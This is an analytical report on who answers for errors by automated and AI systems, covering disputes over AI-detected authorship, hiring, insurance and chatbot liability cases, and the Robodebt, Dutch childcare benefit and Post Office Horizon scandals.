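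An institution's earlier public statements may influence its decision as much as sales do. The Commonwealth, Caine and Almadía prizes had named winners, and withdrawing an award would have embarrassed their judges, whereas the Goncourt had only put Orélien on a list. Hachette is an exception, since it had already published "Shy Girl" in Britain. The three prizes that upheld their awards also examined drafts, which may have genuinely convinced them, so a handful of cases can't show whether the drafts or the fear of embarrassment influenced them more.

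### Whether accusers single out Black writers

Falade called the accusations against him racist. Antena 3's *Un scriitor de succes care semnase un contract* reports his claim that three writers of colour had lost large deals in a year over suspected AI use, while white writers admit using it without trouble. Falade also argued that detectors may mistake the rich metaphors of Yoruba, his first language, for a machine's style. Kundizeza urged African writers and readers to object to such accusations because AI may be biased against Black people. Fitoussi replied that it was absurd to suggest that not being white should shield an author from accusations of plagiarism or lying.

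Bias could arise in two ways. A detector might wrongly flag Black or African writers more often than others. Or it might be equally accurate for everyone, but if people chose to test mainly Black writers' books, the writers it flags would still be disproportionately Black.

There is little direct evidence on whether the detector is biased. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors biased against "non-standard" English, but cites the 2023 Stanford study of older detectors. ČT24 mentions research on racial bias in hiring algorithms, which are a different kind of software. Vara told the BBC that every earlier Caine Prize winner she had tested came out as 100% human. That counts against a large bias but not a small one, because even if she tested all of the roughly 25 earlier winners, a clean result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11%.

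Evidence about who gets tested is mixed. When the Goncourt removed Orélien's novel, nobody had publicly tested the rest of its list. But El País had scanned 175 popular books in Spain the week before it reported on Silva Rojas, and the Stony Brook researchers found "Daggermouth" in a sample of thousands. Simply counting the accused wouldn't show bias either, because the Caine and Commonwealth prizes exist largely to find writers from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. To measure bias in the choice of targets, researchers would need to know about all the books people tested privately, including those that were not flagged.

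### Deciding without a finding

When nobody can establish who wrote a book, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In early October Boréal kept selling Orélien's novel because it had no proof against him, whereas Europa Content dropped Falade because it could not establish that he had written his own work. Almadía's rules went further, allowing it to disqualify a book on any suspicion of AI use, though it chose to investigate instead.

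An author who has to prove that they did not use AI can at best make their claim look likely. As at NeurIPS, an honest author who kept no drafts may have nothing to show, while a dishonest one could ask a chatbot for rough drafts and retype them over several months. The requirement therefore favours authors who can produce good records, whether or not they are innocent.

Fear for reputation also lets an institution act without saying what the author did. If an author is accused of using a machine to write her third chapter, she can produce her drafts, but she can't rebut her agent's statement that he has lost faith in her, because his saying so makes it true. A publisher can likewise cite its commitment to creativity, and a jury can cite other people's analyses. Each imposes a serious penalty without having to defend a finding to anyone, although Bovens's definition of accountability requires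 such a defence.

Publishers sometimes have good reason for this vagueness. They often don't know the truth, and they may be sued for libel if they call an author a liar without proof. But readers will assume the author is guilty anyway. Publishers Lunch reported that publishers were quietly cancelling other books over suspected AI use, so some authors don't get even a vague public statement.

Institutions that clear an author can be just as hard to question. The Caine Prize, the Commonwealth Foundation and Almadía all described the kinds of evidence they examined, but the press accounts do not include the contents of the drafts. Each was also judging its own choice of winner. The Caine Prize can best answer that objection because it used an outside investigator.

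### Fairer ways to decide

Institutions can start by telling writers the rules. Falade said that none of the editors or publishers he met had asked him about AI. Mutsaka's *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Author of AI Writing Allegations* (2026) reports that the prize now requires declarations from publishers that submit stories and from shortlisted writers. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), the 2027 rules ban AI-generated text, even if it has been edited, but allow grammar tools, and organisers need the writer's consent before running a detector. Boréal plans to ask its authors whether and how they used AI. Declarations can't stop writers from lying, but they prevent later arguments about what the rules meant.

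Requiring consent protects unpublished work from a company the writer never chose to deal with. But it can't prevent a newspaper from testing a story after publication, which is how most of these cases began.

A hearing can supply evidence that a score can't. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that the medical residents he assesses sometimes present their reports much less well than they wrote them. A novelist should similarly be able to explain why they moved a scene or removed a character. A hearing would favour confident speakers, so it works best alongside a review of drafts. The scholar James O'Sullivan suggests stylometry, which compares how often an author uses common words such as "the" and "of" across different texts. Stylometry would help less with a first-time author, or with someone like Orélien, whose earlier work included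 other people's sentences.

The Martello Journal, a small literary magazine, has shown how an institution can publish its reasons without ruining the author's reputation. On 30 November it received an anonymous tip about a contributor. Its editors explain in *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) that two detectors flagged the piece, that they recognised common features of AI writing, and that the contributor denied using AI but had no notes to show. They say they are convinced, but not certain, that the contributor used AI. They did not name the contributor, because they are not experts and the accusation could end a career. They also left the piece online, partly because their guidelines had never banned AI.

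The editors took only three days, and the contributor had no one independent to appeal to. But anyone can read the editors' reasoning and disagree with it, which neither Hachette nor the Goncourt made possible.

Prize organisers can't investigate thousands of entries, but they could avoid much of the pressure by checking finalists' drafts before announcing a winner. The Commonwealth Foundation eventually reviewed all five of its regional winners, including the two whose stories Pangram had not flagged. At four hours each, five reviews would take 20 hours. Judges who found a problem then could choose another story without having to defend an award already made.

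## How vendor and deployer divide responsibility: hiring, insurance and customer service

A rejected job applicant often can't tell whether her rejection came from a recruiter, the employer's settings or another company's software. The vendor, which supplies the software, and the deployer, which uses it on people, usually share such a decision, so each can truthfully say that it did not make the whole decision.

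### Two companies and one decision

The vendor chooses what data it trains the software on, what the score measures and which settings deployers can change. Its contract typically makes the deployer responsible for using the product lawfully, disclaims any promise that the product will suit the deployer's purpose, and caps what the vendor must pay if the product fails, often at about a year's fees. The deployer decides which features to switch on, where to set the thresholds and how much its staff should rely on the results. If somebody complains, the vendor can reply that it makes no decisions about anyone, and the deployer that it did not design the software, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

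The contract between vendor and deployer normally can't take away the affected person's right to sue, because she never signed it, but it does affect who pays. In a hypothetical example, an employer spends £20,000 a year on faulty ranking software and has to pay rejected applicants £100,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the vendor pays at most £20,000, even though only the vendor can fix the fault.

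The vendor and the employer also each hold only part of the evidence needed to test hiring software thoroughly for bias. Many large employers handle job applications through software from Workday, an American company. Workday's contracts with its customers forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday knows how its software works and each employer knows whom it turned down, while a rejected applicant knows only that she didn't get the job.

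### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

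Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, instead of bringing a separate case against each employer. But the federal laws he relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts and let him rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In July 2024 Lin allowed the main claims in the new version of the complaint to proceed. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), rejects the idea that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate work to it that they traditionally do themselves, such as turning down applicants.

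At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that designs its software, without the knowledge of the employers using it, to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

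Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. A firm whose staff sort applications for an employer can be liable as its agent, and she thought it would be startling if the firm could escape liability by selling the employer a program that does the same sorting. But she did not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did take part, because they recommended some applicants and rejected others.

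Lin's reasoning handles the gap between vendor and employer well, but it depends on facts that Workday disputes. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Workday's AI recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. Lin ruled at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the complaint is true and decide only whether the claim is plausible.

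Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. He must show the disparity, identify the practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity.

Mobley's record was a good reason to let him look for evidence, but it can't prove the case. Lin compared it to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at a single employer, which is too generous to him because those applicants would have different CVs. Mobley may have sent much the same CV each time, so any weakness in it unrelated to his age or race could have led every employer to reject him. Even if employers interviewed 5% of applicants at random, someone who applied 100 times would have a 0.6% chance of getting no interviews. Workday handled almost a million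 applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, so some people will have had a run like that without any discrimination.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. US age discrimination law allows such collective actions, which each person must choose to join. At this preliminary stage, Lin required little more than plausible allegations that the applicants had been through the same process.

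Workday objected that the group had no members because its software did not recommend anyone, so nobody could have been refused a recommendation. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to a tool that rates an applicant's skills as a strong, good, fair or low match for the job. She wrote that an applicant with a low rating could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend. Workday also objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Lin replied that the number of people Workday was accused of harming did not justify keeping them uninformed about the case.

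Workday correctly called the decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relied on allegations, not evidence (Duffy, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech*, 2025). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit (Winston Cooks, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026, an announcement by Mobley's lawyers), and more than 15,000 did.

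In June 2026 Lin let the plaintiffs add most of their new claims under California law, including an allegation that the software penalises signs of disability or illness such as gaps in employment (ITPro). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, arguing that the case was too expensive and complex for people to pursue alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Their main argument is that a court can decide once whether the screening technology discriminates, because Workday put the same technology into its products for all its customers (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*).

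Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a CV with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says most customers have never used the CV comparison feature (Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*).

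These facts could seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people at all. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no human read the application, but it may have come from a simple rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence. Under Lin's definition, that would not count as a decision by Workday's AI. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, which was missing from the data the plaintiffs had obtained. Without other evidence, the plaintiffs would then be unable to show two of the three things they must prove about age.

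Workday also argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people can't infer from a rejection that AI was involved, but it is little evidence about bias. Suppose a feature cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. Nearly all of them would be rejected or hear nothing with or without it, and only a comparison of interview rates by age would reveal the harm.

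Workday's point about settings is harder to answer, because if employers configure the software very differently, bias at one may not be evidence of bias at another. But the more settings a vendor offers, the more easily it can argue that no two customers are comparable and that a court cannot judge the part of the software they share. In 2025 Lin thought the plaintiffs could use common evidence to show how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. She now has to decide whether the evidence supports that view, and has set a hearing for 9 March 2027.

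If the judge breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), though probably few would. Experts cited in a Reuters report on Boursorama think lawsuits over hiring software are rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use it. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

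### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The American health insurer UnitedHealth owned the company that built its disputed tool, so no outside vendor was involved. But its defence is similar to Workday's.

The tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool and also served the rival insurer Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit.

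In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used an AI tool to override doctors' judgement and end payments too early. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Payerchin (*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, 2023) reported that month that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

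The complaint alleges that patients who appealed got about 90% of these denials overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first figure is not the tool's error rate, though many people have repeated it as one, because patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, and an insurer may give in because fighting costs more than paying. If the figures are right, about 20 patients appealed for every 10,000 denials, and 18 won. Even if only 10% of the denials were wrong, appeals would have corrected fewer than 2% of the mistakes.

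The 0.2% figure looks doubtful for this group. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of all the requests for advance approval that private Medicare plans denied in 2023. The high rate of reversals is better supported. Federal investigators who examined denied stays in nursing facilities found that plans had overturned about 95% of the denials that patients appealed, and 97% where naviHealth had handled the request. This suggests that insurers often refuse care they can't justify when challenged. The two rates are too close to show that nH Predict is much worse than other ways of deciding.

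UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps care providers and families plan what a patient will need. The company said it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, and called the lawsuit meritless.

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a stay predicted to last 20 days could vary by only about five hours. If it applied to an average, a case manager could give one patient more time by giving another less. Either way, staff would find the "guide" hard to ignore, as with the agreement targets described earlier. If the plaintiffs can prove that staff worked under such a target, it will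 be better evidence of who or what really decided than the reversal rates are.

Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal Medicare law blocked most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He also excused the families from first finishing Medicare's long appeals process. The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the judge could consider whether the company had kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

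The families still have to prove that the tool effectively replaced those people. UnitedHealth can point to a doctor who approved each denial, so the case may depend on what the doctors actually did. The same question arose over Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. Tunheim has not ruled on whether the software decided anything or how often it was wrong.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Air Canada had no one else to blame for a customer service mistake, so it tried to disclaim responsibility for its own chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not give such refunds after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, but did not receive the reduction.

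He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote in February 2024 that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Press reports often attribute the separate-entity claim to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline had not explained.

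In Moffatt v. Air Canada, tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following a link, but Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of the site is more accurate than another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

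The reasoning is convincing, but other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada hardly defended itself. The airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers did not have to consider a company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully.

Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove. He had a screenshot of the false statement, the true policy was on the same website, and his loss was the difference in fares. Even so, he spent more than a year pursuing a refund of a few hundred dollars, after the airline had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and offered him a C$200 coupon. Mobley has never seen his score, so he can't take a screenshot of it.

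### A customer with a contract

The Australian government had less difficulty when it was the one harmed. Its employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps to penalise unemployed people who miss their obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

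Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The company did not say whether the model had caused the errors. The department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

The department knew who had written the report, had a contract with them, and could give future work to another firm. It didn't have to prove how the errors arose, because a false reference is a fault in a report whoever or whatever produced it. An unemployed person who loses money through a fault in the penalty system has none of these advantages. Even the department needed an outsider to find the errors, which it hadn't noticed before publishing the report.

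### What changes when software is a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes some of the obstacles to suing vendors. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

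Several of its rules deal with the split between vendor and deployer. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and it can't pay her less because another company also contributed to the damage. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

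The claimant must still prove that the product was defective (less safe than people are entitled to expect), that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it.

These rules would help few of the people in this section, even if they lived in Europe. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not support a claim. Mobley lost job opportunities and Moffatt lost money, so neither would have a claim. A patient like Lokken might have one if his health had worsened because the software ended his care too soon. His family would still have to show that the software caused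 the harm, and the insurer would probably argue that a doctor had made the decision.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A claimant would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The Commission said the law would make it easier to get compensation for discrimination in recruitment. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers.

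A rejected applicant in Europe can still sue the employer under discrimination law. If she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the engineer Galina Meister, that these laws give a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, though a court may count the employer's silence against it. Mobley could show a judge more than 100 rejections, but most applicants who suspect that software rejected them have only one from each employer and no way to find out how it treated everyone else.

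## How complaints fail to correct the system: welfare debts and the Post Office prosecutions

An organisation can correct a faulty system only if someone with the power to change it learns of its errors. Somebody has to complain, and somebody else has to investigate whether the result was right, not just whether staff followed the procedure. Then somebody has to notice that many complaints share a cause. Finally, a person with authority has to change the system and go back to the people it has already harmed. An organisation that handles each complaint well can still fail at the later steps, because staff can refund one complainant without finding out that others have the same problem.

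People complained for years about three public systems, in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, before anyone took that last step. Official inquiries later obtained the internal records, which show unusually clearly where the complaints and warnings stopped.

### How averaging created debts

From July 2015 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Australians on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit fell as they earned more. The tax office usually had only an annual figure for their pay. The Department of Human Services used software to compare the two records. If the records didn't match and the recipient didn't resolve the difference, the software spread the annual pay evenly over the year, a method known as income averaging.

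The following case is invented and the benefit rules are simplified. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the next 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents for every further dollar. The software therefore concludes that the department overpaid her each fortnight by

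(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450

Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

Suppose a man earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for half of them and reported no income. He does owe A$5,850. The tax office has the same annual figure for both people, so averaging can't distinguish between them. Averaging errors also tend to go against recipients, because people usually claim benefit when they are earning less than their average for the year.

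Payslips would settle either case. Department staff had often obtained such records from employers, but under the new scheme recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs they had held five or more years earlier. A recipient who couldn't find her payslips was in the same position as the authors who had kept no drafts, except that the government could take the alleged debt from her tax refund.

Jones's *Fearful and forceless* puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. It concluded that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after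 receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

Government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, set out its main features in June 2014 without mentioning any legal obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers, who replied in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time.

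By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and recipients had begun to win appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled against it several times in 2017. The department could accept each ruling, cancel that person's debt and keep averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal to the second tier, whose decisions were public, so other recipients had no published ruling to cite.

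The department did much the same when people went to court. It dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued in 2019, which removed the reason for her case. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a second test case brought by Deanna Amato. It stopped raising debts based on averaging alone the same month.

The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, investigated the scheme in 2017 but missed a chance to stop it by leaving concerns about its legality out of his report. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the royal commission found that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". A weak investigation can do more harm than none, because officials can cite it when they answer later complaints.

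Some officials did more than overlook the problem. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how lawyers at the Department of Social Services sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

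The government also had a financial reason not to check the debts too closely. It had announced Robodebt as a budget saving, and each false debt that somebody paid counted towards that saving, so the government gained from its mistakes until it had to pay the money back. Recipients who paid because they couldn't find their payslips also made the debts look genuine.

### What happened to the people in charge

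In 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action by refunding what people had paid, cancelling the remaining debts and adding A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 a person. When the victims settled, most of the evidence about what officials had known was still in the government's files. The royal commission later uncovered much more of it, and the victims' lawyers used it to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

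Individual officials faced a slower process. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. It had no power to punish those who had already left.

The royal commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in June 2024 to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the NACC thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and said repeated investigations would be oppressive. It reversed that decision in 2025 after its watchdog criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest. Its March 2026 report (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) named the six as the former prime minister Scott Morrison and the former officials Kathryn Campbell, Annette Musolino,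 Catherine Halbert, Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell.

Independent Australia's opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the commission for hearing all 39 witnesses in private. It also says that coverage of the report "all but exonerated" Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, and Campbell, who headed the department that ran it. It argues that the commission believed implausible accounts. That may be unfair to the commission, which had to decide whether anyone was corrupt. Officials can fail badly at their jobs without being corrupt, so a corruption inquiry is a poor way to hold them accountable for such failures.

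### Dutch childcare benefits

*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of benefit fraud. O'Sullivan blames a statistical risk model that treated dual nationality and low income as signs of dishonesty, and says it was following a narrow instruction to recover as much money as possible. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk.

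But O'Sullivan's description overstates the model's role. From 2013 the model scored applications for childcare benefit, and staff examined those with the highest scores. It did not set the amount a family had to repay. The tax authority also found many of its targets in other ways, such as by investigating a childcare agency and stopping payments to all the parents who used it.

The debts were large because of how the tax authority interpreted the law. The state paid most of a family's childcare costs in advance, and the parents paid the rest. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €10,000, the state paid 90% of it, and a mother could prove only €500 of her €1,000 share, she had to repay the full €9,000. Under a proportional rule, the state would have counted her costs as €9,500 and reclaimed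 €450. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

We can use the same example to separate the two causes. Suppose the authority checks 5% of Dutch parents and 10% of foreign ones, and every check finds a gap like this mother's. The average cost per parent is then:

| | Dutch parents (5% checked) | Foreign parents (10% checked) |
|---|---|---|
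| Proportional recovery | €22.50 | €45 |
| All-or-nothing recovery | €450 | €900 |

The biased selection doubles the cost for foreign parents, while the recovery rule multiplies it by 20 for everyone. The recovery rule would still have ruined thousands of families if the model had been fair, though a different mix of families. Few would have been ruined under a proportional rule, although the model would still have been discriminatory.

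When parents appealed, judges applied the same rule as the tax authority, so the appeals could not show that the rule was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo saying that it had wronged parents who used one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned the next month.

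The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied and it had recognised more than 40,000, but many were still waiting for an assessment of their actual losses.

### A shortfall in the till

Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the British Post Office's branches. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash it should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt.

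Jo Hamilton ran a Post Office branch in a village shop in Hampshire. When Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000, she rang the helpline and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She covered missing sums with her own money and eventually signed accounts she knew were wrong to keep the branch open. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge, which could have sent her to prison.

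Post Office staff told Hamilton and many others that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. A sub-postmaster couldn't easily check this, because she worked alone and rarely met others in the same position. She also couldn't see the full record of what the software had done, or know that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely.

Some helpline staff may have believed it when they told sub-postmasters that nobody else had reported the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches settle their accounts every month and software faults cause a large false shortfall once in every 2,000 settlements. That makes 72 false shortfalls a year. If 50 of those sub-postmasters ring a helpline with 40 staff, each member of staff hears about one such complaint a year, among many calls from people who have simply miscounted. Nobody would see a pattern unless someone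 collected the 50 complaints in one place.

As with AI-text detectors, Horizon's general reliability did not by itself make a prosecuted sub-postmaster likely to be guilty. In the same example, the software is right in 99.95% of settlements. But if sub-postmasters also steal a large sum once in every 2,000 settlements, half of the large shortfalls involve no theft.

### How convictions protected the software

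By autumn 2010, Post Office staff knew that a bug had caused errors in the accounts of dozens of branches, and they met Fujitsu's engineers to discuss it. The meeting notes included a warning that news of the bug could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition" to blame Horizon for other discrepancies. A few weeks later, Seema Misra went on trial for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* recounts that her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about the system. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the verdict would stop other defendants from blaming Horizon.

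When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, it said that defendants could not prove the software wrong without documents that the Post Office withheld, and that with each conviction "the asserted reliability of Horizon was, on the face of it, reinforced". Complaints about a faulty system should make an organisation less confident in it, but the Post Office treated each complainant's conviction as a reason to disbelieve the next complainant.

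Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published his first volume in July 2025. It covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves most of the question of blame to a later volume. City AM's *Post Office chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that the authorities prosecuted about 1,000 people, that only 50 to 60 were not convicted, and that some 236 went to prison. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that the inquiry heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide, and that Williams thought there was a real possibility that the scandal had contributed to 13 suicides.

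Williams's one finding about knowledge was that senior and junior employees "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*. That wording covers both people who lied and people who failed to ask, and the difference will matter a great deal to the police.

Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed under caution 13 of 53 people of interest. The police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say the work could take up to five years longer unless the team grows from 111 investigators to 210.

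Compensation has moved faster but is still slow. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026 and that 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing.

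### The presumption that a computer works

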